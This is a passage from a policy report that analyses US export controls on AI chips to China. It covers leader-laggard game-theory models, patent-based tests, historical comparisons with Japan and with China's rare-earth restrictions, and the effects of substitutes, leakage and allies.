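After a full transfer, the countries are identical, each spends half of its output on arms, and the leader gets 0.50. The leader therefore blocks the transfer to a laggard at 0.05, because sharing would leave it 0.14 worse off. It shares with a laggard at 0.30, which already has enough arms to take nearly half of the consumer goods while producing none. With full technology, that laggard would be rich enough to produce consumer goods too, and the leader would gain 0.15.

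The leader switches between withholding and sharing its technology when the laggard's technology, *a*, is 0.125. If the leader does not share, it gets (√(1 + *a*) − √*a*)² as long as the laggard makes only arms, which equals 0.50 at that point. The leader's payoff is V-shaped, as in Camacho and colleagues' diagram. It falls from nearly 1 when *a* is close to zero to a third when *a* is one third, then climbs back to a half.

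Raising the laggard partway can be worse for the leader than either extreme. If the leader raised the laggard from 0.05 to 0.30 and stopped there, its own payoff would fall from 0.64 to 0.35.

### The low-technology trap

The leader will not share technology with a laggard below the cut-off, so the laggard stays backward, which in turn keeps the leader from sharing. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap. The trap is wasteful because, when the laggard starts at 0.05, a transfer would raise the two countries' combined consumption from 0.82 to 1.00, and the laggard's gain of 0.32 is more than twice the leader's loss. But the model has no way to enforce a promise by the laggard to limit its arms.

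More countries fall into the trap when laggards are bad at using foreign technology. If the laggard could reach only 60 per cent of the leader's level after a transfer, the leader would get 0.40 from sharing, and the cut-off would rise from 0.125 to 0.225. If the laggard could reach only a third, the leader would never share.

The trap shrinks as peace becomes more likely. The cut-off falls to about 0.05 when the chance of peace is 50 per cent, and to below 0.01 when it is 90 per cent. The leader always welcomes a greater chance of peace, but a trapped laggard does not, because it relies on taking part of the leader's output and has fewer chances to do so when peace is likely.

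The simple model wrongly predicts that the United States would share its technology with China. China's output per person, adjusted for prices, is roughly three tenths of the American level, which is above every cut-off just mentioned for a laggard that can absorb the technology fully. China also has about four times as many people. Camacho and colleagues find that a leader always shares with a laggard that has more than three times its resources and can absorb the technology fully. If the laggard has four times the leader's resources and conflict is certain, the leader gets 1.24 after sharing, more than the 1 unit it could make by itself in a peaceful world. The model treats lost goods as the only harm from military inferiority, but governments also worry about other consequences of losing a war.

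Camacho and colleagues also study a version in which each extra worker adds less to the output of consumer goods than the one before. The laggard then puts more of the gain from better technology into arms. If this effect is strong enough, the leader loses from any improvement in the laggard's technology, however small the gap between them. This result fits American policy better, but the leader would then refuse to share technology with any laggard, so the size of the gap would no longer explain its choice.

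### What patents show about sharing technology

Camacho and colleagues tested the model on patents that inventors from one country registered in another between 1995 and 2018. They took the data and basic method from *Cross-border Patenting, Globalization, and Development* (LaBelle, Martínez-Zarzoso and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the equation economists use to predict trade between pairs of countries.

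Each of the 62,176 observations covers one pair of countries, in one direction, in one year. Countries in the upper half of the world patent ranking count as leaders and the rest as laggards. Sanctions between two countries stand in for possible conflict. The gap between two countries is the difference in their patent counts, and the laggard's count stands in for its ability to absorb technology. The method controls for anything specific to a country in a given year, such as a recession, and anything permanent about a pair, such as a shared language.

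The table gives the estimated effects for transfers from leaders to laggards under sanctions, with standard errors in brackets. Both measures are in logarithms.

| How the test defines leaders and laggards | Effect of a larger gap | Effect of a more capable laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half and lower half | −0.096 (0.018) | 0.232 (0.045) |
| Top quarter and bottom quarter | −0.050 (0.026) | 0.173 (0.106) |
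| Ten largest inventors as leaders | −0.027 (0.011) | 0.066 (0.029) |

In the main version, doubling the gap is associated with about 6 per cent fewer patents, and doubling the laggard's own patents with about 17 per cent more. Both results are in the direction the model predicts. Sanctions alone make no clear difference.

The estimated effect of the gap is sensitive to modelling choices. When Camacho and colleagues left out the laggard's ability to absorb technology, the estimate was only −0.012, meaning that doubling the gap was associated with a drop in patents of less than 1 per cent. The estimate also shrinks by more than two thirds when only the ten largest inventors count as leaders. Camacho and colleagues released an earlier version in September 2025 in a working paper series that is not peer reviewed.

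China is one of those ten inventors, so it counts as a leader, and patents that Americans register there do not contribute to either estimate. The sample ends four years before the first chip rule. Whatever the test shows about rich and poor countries in general, it does not cover the United States and China, the pair that matters most for this report.

Patents are a rough measure of technology transfer. A company patents an invention abroad to stop others from copying it there, usually because it expects to sell or compete in that market. The filing is public, but the know-how needed to make the product often stays at home. A shipment of 10,000 H100s would not appear in these data. Companies decide where to file patents, whereas in the model the government makes the choice. The data also cover every kind of technology, including those with no military use.

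Sanctions are also a poor stand-in for the fear of war. Camacho and colleagues chose them because lists of strategic rivalries gave only 75 usable observations and lists of military disputes fewer than 30. But sanctions affect patents directly. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) found that American restrictions reduced the number and quality of patents from targeted Chinese companies, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Companies that already had many patents lost less. If sanctions hurt weak innovators most, some of the pattern in the test could appear even if no government was worried about arms.

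The sanctioned country may also retaliate by weakening patent protection. According to *Impact of geopolitical risks on the innovation activity of multinational corporations*, Russia decreed in March 2022 that anyone using patents from "unfriendly" countries without permission owed the owners no compensation. Foreign companies then have less reason to register patents there, even if their own governments don't restrict what they share.

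### The case for restricting a rival that is catching up

In the leader and laggard model, a laggard that improves on its own eventually gets the leader's help. Many scholars of international relations expect the reverse. Realists hold that states must protect themselves because no world government will. They argue that a state should care about relative gains, meaning whether its rival gains more from a deal than it does, because the rival could later use the difference against it.

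In the model, the leader cares only about its own consumption, but we can change that assumption. When a laggard at 0.30 receives the technology, the leader gains 0.149 and the laggard 0.175. A leader that counted each unit of the rival's gain as a loss of more than 0.85 units to itself would therefore refuse, so a government can have a reason to block a sale that would make it richer.

Power-transition theory implies that a dominant state has a reason to slow a challenger down before it catches up. A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that a major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing order draws level with the dominant one. McCormack and Pascoe applied this reasoning to sanctions in 2017. As Kline and Hwang summarise it in *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), sanctions can prevent a war by weakening the target before the balance of power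 shifts. Their examples include American sanctions on Iran since 1979 and on Japan before the Second World War. Ling Chen and Miles Evers add that a government's ability to act on such fears depends on its relations with companies.

Sichen Li, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has tested a relative-power argument on foreign investment in American companies. She treats governments as trying to maximise their power relative to rivals, even against the wishes of their most successful companies. Li's *Technological Interdependence and National Security-Related Investment Restrictions*, a draft dissertation chapter, examines 700 cases before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. She mapped the network formed by 188,000 patent agreements between Chinese and American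 companies from 2000 to 2021 to find the American companies whose technology others depended on most. These companies were 48 per cent more likely to receive a CFIUS notice than companies at the edge of the network.

Li also compares two similar American chipmakers that Chinese companies tried to buy into. CFIUS examined the deal for Lattice, which held a central position, far more closely than the deal for Kopin, which did not.

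Li's result supports the view that governments guard technology that others find hard to replace. It is weaker evidence that they tighten restrictions when a rival catches up, because she measures how central a company is, not how quickly China is closing the gap. Some of the 48 per cent may reflect buyers' preferences, because CFIUS can review only proposed deals and companies with key technology attract more offers. CFIUS does not publish its cases, so Li assembled them from company reports, news stories and law firm briefs, which probably over-represent prominent cases.

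### The change in American aims in 2022

The relative-power argument predicts changes like Washington's shift in 2022 from staying a couple of generations ahead to seeking "as large of a lead as possible". In the prepared text of his 16 September speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan applied the new aim to foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips" rather than to every product.

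Suppose the best American chip is generation 10 and the older policy means staying two generations ahead. American companies may then sell the rival generation 8. When they reach generation 12, they may sell generation 10, so the rival advances at the American pace. Under Sullivan's aim, the limit can stay at generation 8, and the lead grows from two generations to four. The fixed threshold in the chip rule, issued three weeks after the speech, works this way.

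Sullivan gave more than one reason. He called computing a "force multiplier" for the rest of technology, a reason that would apply even if China were not advancing. He also described a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership", which is a concern about China catching up. Four days earlier the Special Competitive Studies Project (2022), the research group that hosted his speech, had called China America's "most capable technology peer". Sullivan also praised the controls on Russia for forcing its army to use chips from dishwashers, which suggests that he saw controls as a way to damage an enemy too.

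Researchers disagree about how new the strategic use of export controls is. Velliet, in *From nonproliferation to strategic competition*, draws on legal texts, speeches and interviews and finds a fundamental change. After the Cold War, American officials used export controls mainly to enforce the law and stop the spread of weapons. They began using the controls as a strategic tool once they saw Chinese progress as a threat to American leadership. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige accept that the Biden rules were a major shift but argue that the attitudes behind them were not new. Their book, reviewed in Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*, describes an early Cold War policy of keeping a lead in time over the Soviet Union.

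Both views can be right, because the United States used controls to stay ahead of one rival and stopped when that rival collapsed. The important change would then be the emergence of another strong challenger, as power-transition theory suggests.

Stated aims are still weak evidence, because governments have reasons to justify restrictions on security grounds. In a survey experiment for Li's dissertation, *The Political Economy of Trade and Investment Restrictions in High-Tech Sectors*, 1,127 managers of companies in China supported restrictive measures 15 per cent more when given a security justification.

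### American policy towards China since 2018

The timing of American controls fits the catch-up argument fairly well. The Entity List grew from 3 Chinese companies in 1997 to 345 in 2022, with a large jump in 2018, while China was becoming a much more capable competitor. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's finding that China now leads in 57 of 64 critical technologies. The institute counts influential research papers, though, and a country can lead in research on a product it cannot yet make.

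The growth in China's overall power could explain why controls spread after 2018, but the choice of goods may reflect the American position in chips. Washington's strictest controls are on AI chips and the machines that make them, where Chinese companies are well behind and depend on foreign suppliers. It has not placed similar controls on batteries or solar panels, where China is ahead and has little need of American exports.

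The leader and laggard model does not easily explain the timing. It implies that the American government should have become more willing to share as China improved, unless the government came to see war as more likely at the same time. Relations did worsen after 2018, so that is possible, but then worsening relations, rather than the gap between the two countries, explain the change.

The events of 2026 only partly fit the catch-up argument. Chinese chips were improving when BIS opened the way to H200 sales in January, and that improvement may even have been a reason for the decision. A government that always tightens controls against a rising rival would have done the opposite. The tighter rules on rented computing power in November fit the argument better, but no single trend in the balance of power can explain both decisions in the same year.

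### Japan in the 1980s

Japan is a useful comparison because it was an ally that was catching up quickly. By the late 1980s its companies made most of the world's memory chips. In a bibliography of the American literature of the period, compiled for a research centre at Georgetown University, Kline and Hwang cite a 1982 warning that Japan would take the lead in several technologies that matter for power, and that the world balance of power would change significantly by 2000. A 1983 study expressed concern that the American military depended on foreign chips.

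The United States responded mainly with trade policy. Under a 1986 agreement, Japan was to stop selling chips below cost and buy more foreign ones. In 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics because he thought Japan had broken the agreement.

The United States did restrict some of Japan's access to technology. In 1987 Fujitsu dropped its bid for Fairchild, an American chipmaker, after U.S. officials objected, and the next year Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers. Li links CFIUS's new role in that process to the trade conflict with Japan. Congress also objected to how much technology Japan would receive for the FSX, a Japanese fighter based on the American F-16, and Washington withheld the flight-control source code.

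Michael Mastanduno studied the fighter along with disputes over satellites and high-definition television. He concluded in 1991 that worries about relative gains shaped the debate, but that ideology and how American institutions worked influenced the outcomes. A country's progress could therefore alarm Washington without leading to broad export controls.

Japan is evidence against the crude claim that a state will restrict any rival that catches up. The case is consistent with power-transition theory, which applies to challengers that want to change the international order, because Japan relied on American protection. It also fits the leader and laggard model, in which a 90 per cent chance of peace is enough for the leader to share with almost anyone. Rosemary Foot found in a 2017 study that the military side of relations with China distinguishes that case from Japan's. Alarm about Japan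 faded in the early 1990s when its economic bubble burst, so we cannot know what Washington would have done if Japan had overtaken the United States.

### China's own controls on rare earths

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which are used in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology for making these magnets, and it had already banned the export of technology for separating the metals. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In October 2025 it announced wider rules, some of which covered products made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material, but after trade talks it suspended them for a year.

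China was restricting a country that spends about three times as much on its armed forces and is ahead of it in chips. Overall power therefore does not explain these restrictions, but control of a hard-to-replace input does. The magnet technology ban also fits the idea that a leader protects its lead, if we measure the lead by product rather than across the whole economy.

China's lead in rare-earth refining does not explain when it restricted exports. It had dominated refining for about two decades before 2023, and the gap did not suddenly change. The 2025 licence requirements followed American tariffs so closely that retaliation, or a wish for bargaining leverage, is a better explanation.

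China could also act alone, which is unusual. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* sorts past controls by how much of the supply chain the restricting countries held and how well they cooperated. Controls on nuclear technology had both advantages, while American limits on encryption software in the 1990s had neither, and buyers easily found other sources. A state that holds nearly all of an input may not need partners, but American chip controls need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Measuring only a country's own strength will therefore overstate how much it can restrict if its allies make the essential parts.

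### Why so few cases cannot settle the question

| Case | Rival's position | Chance of conflict | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States towards China since 2018 | Rising overall, behind in chips | Substantial | Broad export controls, loosened in part |
| United States towards Japan in the 1980s | Rising overall, ahead in memory chips | Very low | Tariffs, a few limits on takeovers and military technology |
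| China towards the United States since 2023 | More powerful overall, behind in rare earths | Substantial | Licences on a few inputs and bans on some technology |

The two countries that imposed broad controls both faced a likely military opponent, whereas Japan was an American ally. This suggests that hostility is a condition for such controls. But Japan also differs from China in its size, its system of government and its dependence on American troops, and any of these could explain the different treatment. To separate these explanations, we would need a case of a hostile country that was falling behind, or a friendly one that actually overtook the leader.

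Adding more years from the same rivalry adds only limited evidence. The American rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 are closer to one observation than to three, because they came from the same government, worried about the same opponent, and BIS wrote the later rules partly to repair the earlier ones.

The theories also depend on officials' beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. The leader and laggard model can explain any tightening by assuming that officials thought war had become more likely, and the relative-gains argument can explain any loosening by assuming that they thought the buyer would gain little. Testing either idea requires a measure of those beliefs that is independent of the controls.

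Comparing products would be more informative than comparing countries. If the gap drives the controls, BIS should be most reluctant to license the goods in which Chinese buyers are furthest behind. If China's overall rise drives them, BIS should start refusing more licenses for many products at about the same time, including those in which the gap is small. BIS has the necessary records but keeps most of them confidential.

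## How substitutes and catch-up change the best level of control

The harm an export ban does to a buyer depends on the gap between the chip it wanted and the best one it can still get. Suppose a Chinese company wants an H100, and the best Chinese chip has a tenth of its computing power. The ban then takes away nine tenths of the computing power the company would have had. If Chinese chips improve to three fifths of an H100, the same ban takes away only two fifths. In the earlier models, this is a rise in the buyer's import demand elasticity, which lowers the best export tax.

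The ban may also speed up that improvement. A Chinese cloud company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to pay for a weaker one and rewrite its software. When it can't buy them, Huawei gains a customer, research money, and manufacturing practice, which usually raises the share of chips that work. Fear of a ban can have the same effect. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese buyers of ordinary older chips are switching to domestic suppliers as a hedge against future controls, though government pressure and better Chinese products also play a part.

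### A four-year example

Suppose a control stops a rival from importing 100 units of computing power a year. The rival's own chipmakers respond by producing more than they otherwise would have, 10 extra units in the first year, then 30, 70 and 120. (These figures are invented.)

| Year | Imports lost | Extra home output | Net effect that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | −90 | −90 |
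| 2 | 100 | 30 | −70 | −160 |
| 3 | 100 | 70 | −30 | −190 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | +20 | −170 |

Over the four years, the rival ends up 170 units short, but in year four it gets 20 units more than it would have had without the control.

A government that expects the next two years to decide the contest will count this as a success, because the rival loses 160 units in that time, but one preparing for a contest in year four and beyond will count it as a mistake. Within this period, the control is harmful overall only if each year counts at least 3.1 times as much as the one before. If each year counts only twice as much, the weighted total is still −190.

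The length of the period also matters. If the extra output stays at 120 units, the rival gains 20 units a year and makes up its shortfall after another eight and a half years.

The result also depends on how long chips last. If they last four years or more, the rival's stock of computing power equals the running total, and the rival is behind in every year shown. If they last two years, its stock in year four consists of what it acquired in years three and four, and it is 10 units behind. It is ahead in year four only if chips wear out within a year.

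The result in this example depends most on how much of the new home output the control caused. If half of that output would have come anyway, the control added only 5, 15, 35 and 60 units in successive years. The rival is 285 units short over the four years and never gets ahead.

A government may also have reason to wait. If the extra output begins only when the control does, a two-year ban deprives the rival of 160 units no matter when it starts. The government could therefore keep allowing sales and save the ban for the two years that matter most, such as those before an expected war. But a rival that expects this will build factories early, so the ban may be much less effective by the time the government uses it.

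### Deny the best chips, or sell older ones

Supporters of denial emphasise the early years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes Jake Sullivan calling export controls "a new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries and eventually weaken them on the battlefield. In the CSIS debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman argued that the controls have "bought time". They noted that Chinese AI developers were paying double the market price for smuggled chips, but conceded that the time is useful only if the United States uses it to invest.

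Supporters of selling chips to China emphasise the later years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, as saying that conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that conditional H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Marco Macchiavelli, a finance professor who took the other side in the CSIS debate, called the controls "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage and make China more independent.

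The case for selling relies on two claims, one about dependence and one about research. Dependence comes largely from software, because Nvidia's CUDA platform is the standard way to run AI on its chips and code written for it takes work to move. Huawei's competing ecosystem had 5,270 monthly active developers in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. That is very few for a company that wants to replace Nvidia.

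Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that companies invest more in invention when they can sell to a larger market, so export controls act like a tax on the companies the United States relies on for its lead. Critics often object that chip factories are already full, so Chinese orders raise prices without raising output. Bloomfield and Gordon accept this in the short run but reply that companies plan research around the market they expect in the long run. They propose keeping strict controls and giving the affected companies tax credits for research. If that would work, the effect on research is a reason for subsidies, and the case for selling chips to China has to rest on keeping China dependent on American chips.

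A desire to keep Chinese buyers dependent would explain the January 2026 decision quite well. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, and Trump never granted Nvidia's request to sell the newer Blackwell, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The same motive explains the November rule badly. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia depends on Nvidia's software as much as one that buys them, and the chips' owner can end the rental, so a government that wanted dependence above all would have encouraged renting.

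### A threshold that moves with the target's best chip

A fixed limit on which chips may be exported becomes stricter as the seller's chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. They estimate that the recent change in American rules cut the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If Nvidia keeps up that pace and the new limit doesn't change, the old gap will return in about four years.

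A fixed threshold can also become pointless as the target's own chips improve. Once the target can make enough chips above the threshold, the control barely hinders it, but the seller still loses sales.

A government could avoid this by tying the line to the target's best chip, for example by allowing sales of anything up to one and a half times as fast. In the table, the seller's best chip starts at 100 and improves at the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. The target's best chip starts at 20 and doubles every year, which is roughly what Huawei has promised through 2029. (The starting values are invented.)

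| Year | Seller's best chip | Target's best chip | Fixed limit | Moving limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 162 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 264 | 80 | 30 | 120 |
| 3 | 428 | 160 | 30 | 240 |

The target's own chips overtake the fixed limit within a year. Under the moving limit, the seller can always offer a better chip than the target makes, which takes customers and revenue from the target's chipmakers just as they catch up. The best legal export rises from 30 to 56 per cent of the seller's best chip, but only because the target's chips have improved faster than the seller's.

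A rule that allows exports of chips up to the quality of the target's best has serious weaknesses. The government needs to know how good that chip is, and the target can mislead it. A rival that wants better imports will exaggerate its chips' quality, and one that wants to protect its chipmakers will keep quiet about it. The rule would also need a cap on the number of chips sold. A country that can make a few thousand good chips is far from having a million, so unlimited sales of equally good ones could add greatly to its computing power.

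Comparing single chips also understates what the target can do with many chips linked together. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many chips to work on one task, to more than 370 customers, according to The Indian Express.

BIS has not adopted a moving threshold of this kind. Its TPP limits are fixed numbers, and officials move them by issuing new rules.

### What the controls have cost American companies

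The best evidence on the cost to sellers comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. It covers every Chinese addition to three BIS lists of restricted or suspect buyers, a total of 732 organisations, 497 of them companies. Using data on which companies supply which, it compares American suppliers that had a listed customer with suppliers in the same industry, size group and period that did not.

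When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, an average loss of \$857 million per supplier and \$130 billion in total. Bloomfield and Gordon, citing Federal Reserve research, put the loss at more than \$150 billion. Revenue, profitability, employment and bank lending fell too. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those companies would pass the goods on. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

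The listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, which sold more lithography machines to listed Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted its exports.

These lists cover many kinds of goods, so the estimates are not specific to AI chips. A fall in share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, not what it spends on research. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

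CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a study of about thirty companies, reports no impact on innovation from recent controls. The two studies are compatible, because a company can lose sales and lay off staff while protecting its research budget. But the AI boom makes harm to research hard to see. Nvidia reported revenue of \$96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. Its research spending could grow quickly and still be lower than it would have been with Chinese sales.

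The larger estimates of harm to research come from a model. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, models a hypothetical in which American chip companies lose the whole Chinese market. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Semiconductor Export Controls* reports the results as a \$77 billion loss of revenue and a \$14 billion (24 per cent) cut in research. The model links research directly to revenue, so it assumes the effect that CSIS looked for and did not find. The actual controls are also much narrower than this scenario.

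### How many AI chips China can make

Chinese output of AI chips is growing quickly from a low base. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours tighter controls on chipmaking tools, relayed reports that Huawei shipped 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and aims to produce 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, in 2026. Most of the 2025 chips used silicon that TSMC had made before American sanctions stopped the supply. The 2026 target is therefore a better test of Chinese manufacturing, but it counts dies rather than finished chips. If each chip needs two dies, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips, the same number as in 2025.

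Quality and cost are bigger problems. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20 per cent of the chips work. AEI puts China's total capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of that of the American-led supply chain.

Later reports show both progress and shortages. In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current Ascend 950DT in one data centre. But Inc. Russia reported that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent because components were scarce. Leading Chinese developers still train their models mainly on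 Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mostly to run the finished models.

Chinese chips have won a large share of the home market. CSIS cites a forecast by TrendForce, a market research company, that they will reach 50 per cent in 2026. *美禁令催出「中國版輝達」？*, a Taiwanese magazine article by 田, reports that Huawei's executives say Ascend systems already outsell Nvidia's in China. It adds that Huawei cannot meet demand. These shares are weak evidence of quality, because American and Chinese rules both kept most Nvidia chips out. The shortage is more informative, because while Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can make, each imported chip mostly adds to China's computing power and takes few sales from Huawei. This weakens the case for selling now, but that case will strengthen again if Huawei's output catches up with demand.

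### Beijing's limits on buying American chips

When Washington allowed sales again, few chips reached Chinese companies. Nvidia had estimated that losing H20 sales would cost it about \$8 billion a quarter, but after the government began granting licences, sales were only about \$50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by VectorShift. The summary attributes the lack of large orders to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competitors.

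The H200 followed a similar course for most of 2026. An American official called the volume of exports "minimal" in July, and in August Nvidia left Chinese data-centre chips out of its forecast. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold \$2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China under licence, about 2 per cent of the \$108 billion in revenue it had forecast for that quarter. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

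The Chinese government was holding many of these chips at the border. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites two people familiar with the matter who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That is three quarters as many chips as Huawei shipped in 2025. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run finished models.

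The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Even at \$20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost \$12 billion, five times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have sold many of the chips earlier, or the count may be too high.

Chinese companies still want the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about \$900,000, on the unofficial market in mainland China at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. The Chinese government is reluctant to accept them because it does not want the country to depend on American technology. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped shipping.

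Beijing's limits on chip imports undermine the policy of selling to keep buyers dependent, which works only if the buyer's government allows the purchases. They also weaken the effect of an American ban. If Beijing would admit only 20 of the 100 units in the four-year example, a ban would deprive China of 20 units a year instead of 100. It would also do little to increase Chinese output, because Beijing's limits already protect Chinese chipmakers. But those limits may partly be a response to American controls, since China lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July, which gave it good reason to look for a steadier supplier.

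### Did the controls make Chinese AI more efficient?

Critics of the controls often argue that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s. If the critics are right, the controls led to better training methods, a substitute for chips that customs officers cannot stop.

The most direct evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), which tracks how often programmers copied shared code for language models in order to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project linked to China and by 0.012 per project linked to the United States. After the October 2022 rule, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them cheaply, relative to other topics. Jin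 and colleagues describe this as an association. Copying code shows interest in a tool but does not measure gains in efficiency.

Controls that predate the chip rules offer some support. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* reports a study's claim that controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese companies to produce "more high-quality innovations".

The opposing view is that China was already becoming more self-reliant before the chip controls. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to the papers that had used them earlier. The share of matches to papers from China rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China's share passed America's in 2021, a year before the first chip rule. This measures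 where ideas come from, not how efficiently anyone trains a model, and in high-performance computing the American share was still slightly higher in 2025. Girishankar and Borman add that Beijing had made self-sufficiency a goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, long before the chip controls.

Developers everywhere also had reasons to save computing power. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies with plenty of chips contributed to that fall because models that are cheaper to run earn more money. The controls probably pushed Chinese researchers further towards efficiency, but much of the gain would have come without the controls. A better test of the controls' effect would compare Chinese developers with developers elsewhere who had equally few chips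 because they lacked money.

Attributing a rival's weakness to controls is just as hard. In a 1986 report described in the Foreign Service Journal (2025), the CIA estimated that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind American chipmaking. It judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management.

Even if the controls caused efficiency gains, those gains would not necessarily cancel out the controls' effect. Suppose a Chinese developer with 10,000 chips publishes a method that doubles the work each chip can do. An American developer with 100,000 chips can use the same method and still has ten times as much computing power. Little has changed if Washington cares about its lead, but if it fears how a Chinese model could be used in a weapons laboratory, the developer with 10,000 chips is now as dangerous as one with 20,000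 was before. A control that only preserves the ratio then no longer gives the same protection.

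## Allies, third countries and indirect access

BIS aims its AI chip rules mainly at China, but they now affect data centres in Malaysia, toolmakers in the Netherlands and chip designers in Israel. Controls on one rival affect other countries because the rival can get around them in two ways. It can buy from another supplier or, in what is called leakage, it can order the restricted goods or rent time on them through a third country.

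The two routes around the controls run through different countries. The Netherlands and Japan make chipmaking machines that can replace American ones, so Washington needs them to stop selling those machines to rivals. Malaysia and Singapore make no substitute for an H100, but they host data centres with many H100s, so Washington needs to know who uses those chips.

### How much other suppliers matter

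Suppose a Chinese buyer spends 20 per cent of its chip budget on American products, 40 per cent on products from American allies and 40 per cent on Chinese ones. The products are imperfect substitutes. If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent, the buyer's purchases from it fall by about *ε* per cent relative to its purchases from the others. When suppliers with a share *s* of the budget stop selling, the cost of getting the same use out of the rest is multiplied by:

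$$(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{\varepsilon-1}}$$

The table sets *ε* at 3. In the last column, the buyer can still get the banned chips through third countries at twice the normal price, which is what Chinese developers were reportedly paying for smuggled chips. (The shares are invented.)

| Who stops selling | Rise in the buyer's costs, no leakage | Rise in the buyer's costs, with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 12% | 8% |
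| United States and allies | 58% | 35% |

The coalition controls three times as much of the supply as the United States does, but its ban raises the buyer's costs nearly five times as much, because each supplier that leaves makes the buyer more dependent on those that remain. Resale through third countries limits this increase. If resale added only 20 per cent to the price, the ban would raise costs by 11 per cent instead of 58.

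Alekseev and Lin find the same pattern in a much larger model. They extend their two-country model, with its contest between armies, to three regions: the United States, China and the rest of the world, which at first takes no part in the contest. Each region has fixed amounts of labour and other resources, so wages and prices adjust when trade changes. Alekseev and Lin change trade taxes and compare American with Chinese military equipment and consumption before the change and after prices have adjusted.

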